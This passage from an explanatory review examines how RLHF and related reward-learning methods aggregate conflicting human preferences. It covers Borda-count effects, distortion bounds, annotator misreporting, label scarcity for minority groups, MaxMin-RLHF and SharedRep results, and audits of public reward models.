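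GPT-4o both supplied the preferences and judged the retrained models, with no human judges. On 120 hand-labelled pairs, its accuracy was 86 percent for traditional versus secular-rational values and 78 percent for survival versus self-expression. The experiment is good evidence that varied responses make a consistent preference easier to learn. But because GPT-4o filled both roles, the experiment can't show that religious users would like the resulting model, which might score well by mentioning faith in every answer.

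The two dimensions are also coarse. They don't separate a Catholic from a Hindu, and they have no obvious bearing on humour, dialect or how much detail a reader wants. The researchers chose them to show that ordinary sampling misses even broad, well-known differences. They acknowledge that the evidence for their remedy is weaker, because they would need to test many other kinds of preference. The remedy also depends on what the model treats as diverse, so any perspective the model leaves out will stay missing.

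### The Community Alignment dataset

The same researchers used this sampling method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. In the first round of a conversation, annotators saw three deliberately varied responses and one default response. In later rounds, all four were varied. The typical annotator made 67 comparisons, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on the same prompt. Annotators also explained their choice in words for 44 percent of comparisons.

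The researchers asked annotators for their personal opinions and told them to ignore what the company might value. Annotators wrote many of the prompts, which could cover religion and politics. Llama wrote the rest, and the researchers told it to avoid subjects including politics, health and human rights. The prompts that many people judged therefore leave out some of the topics on which groups are most likely to disagree.

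Recruitment fell short of the researchers' targets. Some groups were so scarce in the first round of collection that the researchers ran a second to find more of them, but 69 percent of the Indian annotators were still men. The researchers then selected 2,215 people whose age, gender and ethnicity came close to the target shares in each country, but they couldn't also balance education. In France, half of all the annotators had at least started a graduate degree. Political views were uneven too. Among the Italian annotators, 27 percent placed themselves on the left and 9 percent on the right, although many gave no position.

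Some of the obstacles were practical. Annotators over 55 struggled with the software, and staff had to help them by video call. All annotators also needed basic English, because the instructions were in English and the company checking the work had to be able to read their explanations. As a result, the Hindi, Portuguese, French and Italian comparisons contain no judgements from people who speak only those languages.

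## How pooling conflicting labels settles whose preference counts

Even a dataset with labels from every group would contain conflicting preferences. A reward model gives each response a single score, so where people disagree, training has to produce a compromise. That compromise follows from the Bradley–Terry loss, and developers seldom choose it deliberately.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

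*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but isn't given to the reward model. The clearest case is the annotator's identity. Annotators may prefer different responses depending on their income or religion, but the reward model receives only the prompt and the responses. Hidden context also includes lapses of attention and, if the developer mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels, the instructions each annotator followed. The reward model can learn only how often people prefer one response to another across all these circumstances.

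Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training on pooled, conflicting labels ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each alternative. If 60 percent of people prefer it to one alternative and 90 percent prefer it to the other, its Borda count is 75 percent.

The proof assumes that annotators compare every pair of responses equally often, that labels are unlimited, and that training can give each response any score. Let $p(a,c)$ be the share of people who prefer response $a$ to response $c$. When the loss is at its lowest, a tiny change to any one score makes no difference to it. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for every response $a$,

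$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

The left side adds up the model's predicted win rates for $a$ against each alternative, and the right side adds up the real ones. So the model gets each response's average win rate right, but it can be wrong about individual pairs.

Next, we add a comparison of $a$ with itself, which counts as half a win on both sides. The left side becomes $f(r(a))$, where $f(t) = \sum_c \sigma(t - r(c))$. Since $f$ is the same function for every response and always increases with $t$, a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher score.

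*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this equation to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. It also explains that a real reward model may not follow the Borda count exactly, because the model has few labels and scores all responses with the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. If the reward can only be a weighted sum of fixed features, it can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees which is better.

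### When a strong need loses to a mild preference

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from its customers' feedback. Some of its responses describe the Pell Grant, American federal aid for low-income students. Most of the customers are well off and would rather read about something else. The researchers suggest that 80 percent might be high-income, and the benefits in this table are invented to go with that figure:

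| Users | Share | Benefit from grant information | Benefit from other content |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 80% | 0 | 0.1 |
| Low-income | 20% | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.20 | 0.08 |

If everyone chooses the response that benefits them more, 80 percent of the labels favour the other content, and its score is higher by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. But the grant information has 2.5 times the average benefit. The scores would be the same even if the grant information were worth 100 to each low-income student, because a label records which response someone preferred, not how much it mattered to them.

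The low-income students already supply their full share of the labels. Recruiting more of these students would reverse the result only if they supplied more than half of them.

Real choices are noisier, so the labels can carry some information about how strong people's preferences are. People who barely care might choose almost at random, while those with a lot at stake choose consistently. Suppose each person prefers one response to another with probability $\sigma(\eta d)$, where $d$ is the difference in benefit to that person and $\eta$ is how closely choices follow benefits. With $\eta = 1$, only 47 percent of the labels favour the other content, so the reward favours the grant information. With $\eta = 10$, 58 percent do, so the reward favours the other content. The reward switches from one to the other at about $\eta = 5$.

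Strong preferences still count for less than their full strength, because nobody can choose a response more than 100 percent of the time. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) similarly concludes that, when rewards are weighted sums of features, standard training recovers an average of people's preferences that gives less weight to users who strongly favour one response.

Average benefit isn't always the right standard. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Few people would mind a chatbot mentioning financial aid too often for the sake of those who need it, but another small group might want just as strongly for it to abuse their opponents. There is also no agreed unit for comparing one person's benefit with another's.

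### How the other responses decide the winner

The Pell Grant case could suggest that pooling always favours the majority. With only two responses it does, if people choose consistently. A third response can change the result. Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. These are the shares who prefer the response in each row to the one in each column:

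| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

If annotators compare only A and B, the reward model scores A higher by 0.41. If they also compare each with C, which hardly anyone would want, B has the higher Borda count and scores about 0.31 higher than A, even though nobody's preference between A and B has changed. The model then predicts that 58 percent of people prefer B to A, when only 40 percent do.

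B wins because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40 percent rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable responses. This can protect a minority from an answer it dislikes, but critics object that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones.

The compromise can also leave people worse off on average. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, response A gives 60 percent of people a benefit of 10 and the rest nothing, B gives 90 percent a benefit of 3 and the rest 1, and C gives everyone 2. The learned reward ranks B first, even though A has the highest average benefit (6, against 2.8 for B) and a majority prefers A to each of the others.

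A developer therefore influences the outcome by choosing which responses annotators see, and how often. In the 60 to 40 example, if pairs are drawn at random from a pool of responses, B overtakes A once C makes up more than a fifth of the pool. A language model usually generates the pool, and it may repeat the same answer in slightly different words many times. Halpern and colleagues warn that such near-duplicates can change the scores of unrelated responses, so a few extra paraphrases of C could decide whether A or B scores higher.

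According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers take a majority vote on each pair of responses before training. The reward then follows a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat. In the 60 to 40 example, A beats both B and C, so A wins under this rule. Taking a majority vote first may therefore change which group's preference prevails.

### How far the result can fall short of the best average

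Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much pooling can reduce users' average benefit. They assume that each user gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from every response and prefers one response to another with probability $\sigma(\eta d)$, as above. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any policy could achieve to the average benefit the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users might get, on average, half the benefit they could have had.

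Some loss is unavoidable. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}}$$

even with unlimited users. Gölz and colleagues suggest a realistic value for $\eta$ by supposing that someone picks the worst possible response over the best one 1 percent of the time. That makes $\eta$ about 4.6 and the lowest possible distortion about 2.34.

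One method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves this minimum. It doesn't give responses scores. It looks for a policy whose responses people would prefer, or like equally well, on average when compared with those of any rival policy. RLHF and DPO do worse. The table shows roughly how distortion grows when $\eta$ is large:

| Method | Free to move away from the reference model | Kept close to the reference model |
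|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per user | $\eta/2$ | $\eta/2$ |
| Nash learning | $\eta/2$ | $\eta/2$ |
| RLHF and DPO | $\eta$ | Exponential in $\eta$, or unlimited |

Gölz and colleagues showed that distortion in the first RLHF case was at most about $\eta^2/4$. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) lowered that limit to twice the lowest possible distortion. At $\eta = 4.6$, users would get at least 21 percent of the best achievable average benefit from a model trained without a penalty for drifting, and at least 43 percent under Nash learning.

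The exponential result depends on an unusual mismatch between the responses being compared and those the reference model usually generates. For example, there might be three responses, X, Y and Z, where nearly all comparisons involve Z but the reference model almost never generates it. Training fits those comparisons closely and ranks X and Y mainly by how each does against Z. A tiny minority that loves Y can then put it ahead of X, even though X gives far more benefit on average. The penalty for drifting from the reference model keeps the policy from generating Z often, so it produces Y instead of X. Gölz and colleagues don't know how bad RLHF can get when the compared responses come from the reference model itself, a setup closer to the standard pipeline.

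All of these are worst cases for the average over all users, and a method with a good average can still treat a group badly. In the 60 to 40 example, Nash learning always gives A, because a majority prefers A to each alternative, so 40 percent of users always get their last choice. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that the guarantee for Nash learning doesn't extend to subgroups. They tested Nash learning on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. For the worst-served group, the best fixed mix of coffees would have given 28 percent more benefit than Nash learning did, and 8 percent more than a method that can serve different groups different mixes.

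### What anonymous labels cannot reveal

Developers can't always avoid these losses by working out from the labels how many people hold each view and how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues show why with two imaginary populations. In both, response A is worth 0 to everyone. In the first population, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so it is better than A on average. In the second, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, so it is worse than A on average. If everyone always chooses the response they value more, both populations produce labels that split 50 to 50, so even a developer with unlimited labels couldn't tell which population had supplied them.

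Noisy choices don't solve the problem. Gölz and colleagues prove their lower limit using a small minority with one strong need. With $\eta = 4.6$, suppose 2.3 percent of users get a benefit of 1 from one special response and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets nothing from the special response and 0.01 from each of the others. Labels then split 50 to 50 on every pair, because the minority's strong preference exactly offsets the majority's weak one. The special response has 2.3 times the average benefit of any other, but the labels can't be used to identify it.

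Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out which extra questions would help. They consider a 50 to 50 split that could come from any of three populations:

| Population | Same person answers differently when asked twice | Two people answer differently | Would choose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 0% | 50% | 0% |
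| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Ordinary preference data contain only the middle column, which is the same for all three populations. A developer can find the two camps by asking people twice, and the ties by letting them decline to choose. Telling the three populations apart takes both methods, and the right response differs for each population. Averaging makes sense for people who waver, but it overrides half the population if there are two camps.

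Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data. They also assume that a person's second answer doesn't depend on the first, except through that person's lasting preferences. Real annotators may remember what they chose and repeat it, which would make uncertain preferences look firm.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) proves that two different populations can produce identical data even when each person compares the same pair several times. However, Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole mix of preferences when people's preferences follow a simple pattern, such as a weighted sum of known features, and some further conditions hold.

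All these approaches require the developer to know which labels came from the same person. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about annotators, no method that minimizes an average loss, including standard reward training, can reliably estimate how much preferences vary. Researchers therefore can't recover the mix of preferences behind the public HH-RLHF data, which don't identify annotators.

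### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible scores in place of a single number. The range is meant to reflect how much the response's value depends on hidden context. In one version, the model learns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response, and predicts that people prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability

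$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If labels for a response are hard to predict from its text, the model can fit them better by widening its range. A second version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores.

The researchers trained these models on HH-RLHF without telling them which labels reflected helpfulness and which harmlessness. They then measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between responses, with the rest attributed to hidden context:

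| Training labels | Mean and standard deviation | Ten possible scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected more hidden context when the labels were mixed. However, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard, to stop a model from inferring the standard from the prompt. A model could do this with the original data because most prompts in the harmlessness half were provocations. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labels only 63 percent of the time when both used the same standard, so some of the disagreement in the mixed data came from the relabelling.

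The ranges also helped with safety. The researchers collected 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed labels scored the harmful response higher in 25 percent of pairs. The ten-score version did so in 32 percent of pairs when the researchers used its average score, but in only 13 percent when they used the score near the bottom of each range. The ten-score version's accuracy on helpfulness was 66 percent, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model.

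Ranking by the bottom of the range penalizes any response that divides people. This is sensible when a response is helpful but dangerous, though it could harm a minority that badly needs something most people would rather skip, such as the grant information. The researchers didn't test the method on labels from different groups of people. A wide range also doesn't show whether two groups disagree or everyone is unsure.

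### A simulation of preference averaging

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tried to measure the cost of pooling directly. They simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20. One group preferred concise answers, one detailed answers and one technical, formal answers. The raters made 971 comparisons, and the researchers held back a quarter of the raters for testing. They trained one reward model on everyone's labels, then sorted the labels into three clusters and trained a separate reward model on each. These are the shares of test choices that the models predicted correctly:

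| Group | One pooled reward | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Group 1 | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Group 2 | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Overall | 46.9% | 67.9% |

The groups were equal in size, although Gopinadh and colleagues call Group 1 the majority and conclude that averaging lets the majority dominate and serves minorities poorly. The pooled model also did slightly worse than a coin toss, so it had learned almost nothing useful about anyone's preferences.

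A well-fitted pooled model should have done better. Members of each group chose the response their group preferred 80 to 85 percent of the time. For any two responses, at least two of the three groups will usually prefer the same one, and a reward that matched their preference would predict about 60 percent of choices correctly. A perfect reward for each group would predict about 83 percent. The difference between 60 and 83 percent is a better estimate of the accuracy lost to pooling here than the measured gap, which also includes the pooled model's failure to reach 60 percent.

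The differences between groups are also uncertain. A quarter of the 971 comparisons, split among three groups, is about 80 each. With so few, the highest and lowest group accuracies would typically differ by about 9 points even if the true accuracies were equal. The gap was 9.6 points with separate rewards and 15.9 with the pooled one, so chance could explain much of both. Gopinadh and colleagues describe their study as a diagnosis of one possible failure. They used a simple statistical model in place of a neural reward model and didn't train a language model on the result.

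### Reasons to misreport a preference

Under a Borda count, people can sometimes get a better outcome by lying about what they prefer. In the 60 to 40 example, B wins if everyone answers honestly. But if just over a third of A's supporters falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average win rate falls below A's 60 percent, and A wins.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the problem extends beyond the Borda count. They found that people can also gain by lying under two methods designed for conflicting preferences. Under one, a single dishonest annotator could in the worst case destroy nearly all of the benefit to the group by exaggerating a preference about something nobody else cares about.

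Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a method that never rewards annotators for lying may achieve only $1/k$ of the best average benefit, where $k$ is the number of annotators. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting, which leaves only crude rules such as always following the same person. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines a fairer rule of this kind, which gives every annotator an equal chance of deciding by following one picked at random. Alipour and Goyal show that this rule's distortion grows in proportion to the number of responses.

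These proofs show what could happen, but neither Siththaranjan and colleagues nor Kleine Buening and colleagues document annotators actually lying. To lie effectively, an annotator would need some idea of what others prefer and which responses they will see. Most contractors have little reason to go to that trouble, but an organized group of volunteers or users might. One person can also have a lot of influence when a few people supply most of the labels, as they did for Anthropic's early data. Consistency checks wouldn't catch someone who lies the same way every time.

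Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose a partial remedy. A developer would estimate a separate reward for each annotator and take the median on each feature, so that one person's exaggeration can't move the result far. Under some assumptions about the available policies, the gain from lying shrinks as each annotator supplies more labels. The method therefore requires a record of who made each choice and enough varied labels from each annotator.

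## How scarce labels from a group make its reward unreliable

A developer who knows each annotator's group can fit a separate reward to each group's labels, avoiding the compromise that comes with pooling. But a group's reward can still be poor if the group supplied few labels. Suppose 60 percent of a group prefers response A to response B. In a random sample of ten members, a majority will prefer B about one time in six, but in a sample of 1,000 this almost never happens.

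### Error and the number of labels

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a limit on this kind of error. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum, $r(x,y) = \theta \cdot \phi(x,y)$. Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ numbers, or features, that describe the prompt and response, and developers usually take them from the last layer of a language model. Training has to find the weights $\theta$. If $\theta^*$ are the true weights and $\hat\theta$ the weights fitted to $n$ labels, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

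$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The constant $C$ accounts for other factors, such as how large the rewards can get. The $\Sigma$ on the left means that the error is measured only on the kinds of comparison in the dataset. If the labels leave some weights undetermined, the full version has an extra term, which must shrink in proportion to $1/n$ to keep the same rate.

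For a reward fitted to one group, $n$ is the number of labels from that group. If a minority supplied 1,000 labels and the majority 99,000, the minority's bound would be $\sqrt{99}$, or about ten, times looser. Halving the minority's bound would take 3,000 more labels from that group. Doubling the whole dataset with the same mix of annotators would shrink both bounds by 29 percent, but the minority's would still be about ten times looser.

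The reliability of a group's reward depends on the number of labels from that group, not its share of the total. A group with 1 percent of 10 million labels has 100,000, which may be plenty. Reliability also depends on the number of features the reward is learned from. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has 768 features in its last layer, so 1,000 labels are little more than one per feature.

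The actual error may be much smaller than this upper bound. However, Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can beat this rate in the hardest cases, even when the data cover the best responses reasonably well. They assume that everyone whose labels go into the fit shares the same true weights. Group members often disagree, so more labels would bring the fitted reward closer to a compromise within the group, not to what each member wants.

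### Coverage

Suppose the minority's 1,000 labels include 900 about recipes, 100 about schoolwork and none about immigration forms. For each topic, the reward has a separate weight for how much the group likes detailed answers. The limit on the weight's error is three times as large for schoolwork as for recipes, because the group supplied a ninth as many labels. For immigration forms there is no limit, since every weight fits the labels equally well. Another 99,000 recipe labels would make the recipe weight very accurate but would not help estimate the weight for immigration forms.

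A neural network would estimate the reward from other prompts, as with the spiritual replies that annotators never saw, and these labels couldn't correct a wrong estimate.

Gaps in coverage become more serious when the trained model writes different responses from those in the dataset. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives a bound on how much the error can grow. Each kind of response has a ratio, which is how often the trained model produces it divided by how often it appears in the data. The average squared error can grow by at most a factor equal to the largest of these ratios. For example, if a dialect appears in 0.1 percent of the data and in 20 percent of the model's responses, its ratio is 200. If that is the largest ratio, an average squared error of 0.01 on the data could grow to as much as 2 on the model's responses. This worst case occurs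 when all the error is in the dialect responses, which are so rare in the original data that a test on similar data would barely detect it.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO can't guarantee a good policy unless the data cover every response any policy might produce. RLHF with a separate reward model only needs the data to cover responses from policies close to the reference model, because it samples new responses during training and directly penalizes drift from that model.

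Song and colleagues call this kind of RLHF "online", but it adds new responses without adding new human judgements. If the reward is wrong about immigration forms, sampling more answers will produce more scores with the same mistake.

New human judgements could correct the reward. Zhu and colleagues suggest collecting them on pairs of responses that differ in the ways the existing labels cover worst. In the example, even 100 comparisons about immigration forms would help estimate the missing weight more than any number about recipes. They would have to come from members of the group, or at least from people with the same preferences.

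### Scoring uncertain responses lower

If a developer can't collect new labels, one precaution is pessimism, judging each option by a low estimate of its value when data are scarce. Suppose response A has an estimated score of 2.0, give or take 0.3, and response B has 2.4, give or take 1.5. A pessimistic method chooses A, even though B has the higher estimated score, because A's low estimate is 1.7 and B's is 0.9.

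Pessimism guards against estimates that are high by chance. When many responses have little data, a few will have such estimates, and a model trained to seek high scores will learn to produce those responses. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which choosing the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, however many labels there are. With pessimism, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of labels.

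The usual penalty for drifting from the reference model has a similar purpose, and Zhu and colleagues see their result as a justification for it. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, consider it too weak for some policies and too strict for others. They trained a reward model to give low scores to responses that a policy had picked for their high scores, while still fitting the preference labels. A language model then wrote several summaries of each post, and the reward model selected one. With the pessimistic reward model, the selected summary beat a human-written one 39.2 percent of the time, compared with 32.0 percent for an ordinary reward model. Xu and colleagues also warn that too much pessimism excludes good policies by underrating them.

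Pessimism, which lowers a reward estimate more when fewer labels support it, could make a model less likely to write responses that underrepresented groups value. Suppose two responses both have an estimated score of 1.0. The majority values the first kind of response, which has 99,000 relevant labels, and only a minority values the second, which has 1,000. If the developer subtracts $20/\sqrt{n}$ from each estimate, where $n$ is the number of relevant labels, the scores become 0.94 and 0.37. With a KL penalty weight of $\beta = 1$ and a reference model equally likely to write either response, the trained model would write the first 1.8 times as often as the second.

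This is an inference from the method, because neither Zhu and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues divided annotators into groups. Zhu and colleagues write that pessimism "discounts actions that are less represented in the observed dataset", and those actions could easily include responses that only a small group values. The same discount could protect the group, for example by keeping the model from adopting a bad answer that two or three members of the group happened to choose.

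### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, try to protect minorities by changing what the language model is trained to maximize. They first prove that a single reward can't serve groups with different preferences equally well. They compare the reward a group would get from a model trained for that group alone with what it gets from a model trained on everyone's pooled labels. With two groups, the difference is at least

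$$c \cdot \varepsilon\,(1 - \eta)$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the groups' preferences differ, $\eta$ is the group's share of the labels, and $c$ depends on the features and the training settings. The result holds even with unlimited labels, so it concerns pooling, not scarcity. The factor $1-\eta$ only rises from 0.5 to 0.99 as a group's share falls from half to 1 percent, so the guaranteed loss depends mostly on how different the groups are.

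MaxMin-RLHF therefore fits one reward $r_u$ to each group $u$ and looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\min_u\, \mathbb{E}[r_u(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

At each training step, MaxMin finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the policy in that group's favour. For example, one policy might give the majority a reward of 0.9 and the minority 0.3, while another gives both 0.6. If the majority makes up 90 percent of users, the first policy has the higher average, 0.84 against 0.60, but MaxMin chooses the second because its lowest group reward is higher.

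If the developer doesn't know who belongs to which group, the algorithm can group annotators by their choices. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their labels, refits the models, and repeats. The developer still has to know which labels came from the same person and choose how many groups to look for.

Rewards are also hard to compare between groups, because labels determine only the differences between scores. Adding 5 points to every score in one group's reward would fit the labels just as well, but that group would then look much better off, and the algorithm would favour the other one. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) acknowledge this in *SharedRep-RLHF* and assume that each reward is a weighted sum of features to make the comparison meaningful.

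Chakraborty and colleagues tested their claim about single rewards on GPT-4 playing annotators with two different sets of preferences. These are the shares of test choices that one pooled reward model predicted correctly as they changed the mix of annotators:

| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority | Both groups weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% |
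| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% |

When majority data outnumbered minority data 10:1 in training, the reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss would. On a test set with the same mix, overall accuracy would be 68.9 percent, almost the same as with equal groups, which would hide the model's poor accuracy for the minority.

They then trained Tulu2-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, on three pairs of opposing preferences. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. With MaxMin, win rates were between 54.5 and 60.0 percent for all six groups. With one pooled reward and a 10:1 mix of majority and minority preferences, win rates were 54 to 56 percent for the majority and 45 to 46 percent for the minority. Each test used 50 prompts, so chance alone would typically shift a win rate by about 7 points.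 But the minority did worse in all three pairs, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any single figure.

This experiment didn't test whether MaxMin works when a minority is scarce, because MaxMin learned from 60 simulated users divided evenly between the two groups. Only the pooled reward models were trained on unequal shares. In a smaller experiment, where the minority supplied 20 percent of the labels, the majority preferred positive film reviews and the minority preferred short ones. MaxMin produced reviews that were both positive and short.

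### When the worst-off group is also scarce

Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film review experiment with smaller minorities. As the minority's share fell, MaxMin's reviews suited that group less and less, even though the algorithm still optimized for whichever group was worse off. The minority needed about 20 percent of the labels before its results came close to the majority's. MaxMin relies on an estimate of what each group wants, and that estimate gets worse as the group's labels become scarce.

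The 20 percent figure comes from one dataset, a small GPT-2 model and simulated preferences, so it isn't a general threshold. With a larger dataset, a much smaller share could be enough.

Mukherjee and colleagues propose learning some features from everyone's labels. Majority and minority may both want correct answers, for example, even if they disagree about length. In their method, SharedRep-RLHF, each group's weights take the form

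$$\theta_u = B\,w_u$$

where $B$ is a table of $K$ shared features that all the labels help to estimate, and $w_u$ is how much group $u$ cares about each one. In the film review experiment, $K$ was 2. A separate reward for the minority would have 768 weights to find, whereas with shared features the minority's own labels only have to settle how to divide its weight between two.

Mukherjee and colleagues derive an error bound for every group that depends on the total number of labels $N$ instead of the group's own number. In the earlier example, the minority's bound would shrink tenfold, because $N$ is 100,000. But this can't be right for very small groups. If a group supplied no labels, other people's choices would not show how much it cares about each feature, however large $N$ was. The whole dataset can help in learning the shared features, but the group's own weights must still be estimated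 from its own labels, although sharing features leaves far fewer weights to estimate.

### How much sharing helped

The researchers tested the method on two tasks with simulated preferences. For film reviews, the majority wanted short text, and the minority cared 70 percent about a positive tone and 30 percent about brevity. For school maths problems, both groups gave correctness a weight of 20 percent. The rest went to brevity for the majority and to step-by-step explanation through guiding questions for the minority. The table shows the minority's average score, with higher numbers better:

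| Minority's share of labels | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

A model trained on the groups' true rewards scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on maths. SharedRep closed part of the gap at every share tested on reviews, but on maths it beat MaxMin only when the group's share was 10 percent or less. One likely reason is that shared features limit which rewards the model can learn for a group. This does little harm when the group has hardly any data, but more once the group has enough labels to fit a reasonable reward separately.

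Mukherjee and colleagues report that SharedRep improves win rate by up to 20 percent. This figure comes from the maths task with a 5 percent minority, where the win rate rose by about 20 percentage points, from 4.9 to 25.3 percent. A response won if it scored higher, by the minority's standard, than one from the model trained on true rewards, so SharedRep's responses still failed to win about three times out of four.

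In the same test, the majority's win rate fell from 30.4 to 9.5 percent, according to an extended version of the paper (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025). MaxMin had apparently trained a model that suited the majority, the opposite of its purpose, and SharedRep moved it back towards the minority. MaxMin also did better on maths with a 1 percent minority than with 5 or 10 percent, which the error bound would not predict. Results may vary a lot between training runs.

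The extended version includes a third task, based on HH-RLHF, in which the simulated majority cared mostly about harmlessness and the minority only about helpfulness. SharedRep raised the minority's win rate from 33 to 34 percent when the minority supplied 1 percent of the labels, and from 30 to 32 percent when it supplied 10 percent. The majority had the lower scores in this task, so protecting the worst-off group meant protecting the majority rather than the group with few labels.

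### When groups share too little

Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that SharedRep works no better than MaxMin when two groups have no preferences in common. The minority's distinctive features must then be learned from its own few labels, so its reward is again unreliable.

Groups with opposite preferences also can't easily share features in this method, because a group's weights can't be negative. If the majority likes formal answers and the minority dislikes them, the two groups can't use one "formality" feature with opposite signs. The minority needs a separate feature for informality, and the majority's labels are of little help in estimating it.

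Setting $K$ too low could make things worse. The majority supplies 99 percent of the labels, so it largely determines which features the fit keeps, and the fit may leave out a trait that only the minority cares about. The minority's reward would look precise while omitting what makes the group different. Mukherjee and colleagues tried several values of $K$ and chose 2 for reviews and 16 for maths. They could check the results against the groups' true preferences because they had written those preferences themselves. A developer working with real people would need extra labels from the minority to do the same.

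## What audits of reward models have found

Developers seldom publish the labels used to train a reward model, but many publish the model, so outsiders can give it text and study the scores. Researchers have compared those scores with real users' choices and answers to opinion surveys. They have also tested whether the scores change with a text's dialect or a person's race or gender.

### Agreement with real users

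Li and colleagues tested nine public reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on PRISM, the dataset in which people from many countries rated chatbots' answers. For each of nine attributes, they calculated the agreement disparity, the largest gap between groups in how often a model ranked answers as the group's members did. The disparities below are in percentage points:

| Attribute | Groups | People in smallest group | Average disparity | Lowest and highest | Models with p < 0.05 |
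|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 10 | 3 | 11.6 | 7.8–16.1 | 8 of 9 |
| English proficiency | 5 | 5 | 7.7 | 4.2–11.1 | 4 of 9 |
| Location | 9 | 43 | 5.9 | 2.7–8.1 | 8 of 9 |
| Ethnicity | 7 | 8 | 5.8 | 3.5–8.4 | 9 of 9 |
| Education | 8 | 3 | 4.4 | 2.5–6.0 | 2 of 9 |
| Age | 6 | 95 | 3.7 | 1.0–5.4 | 8 of 9 |
| Employment | 7 | 43 | 3.7 | 1.3–5.3 | 8 of 9 |
| Marital status | 4 | 21 | 3.6 | 2.0–7.3 | 7 of 9 |
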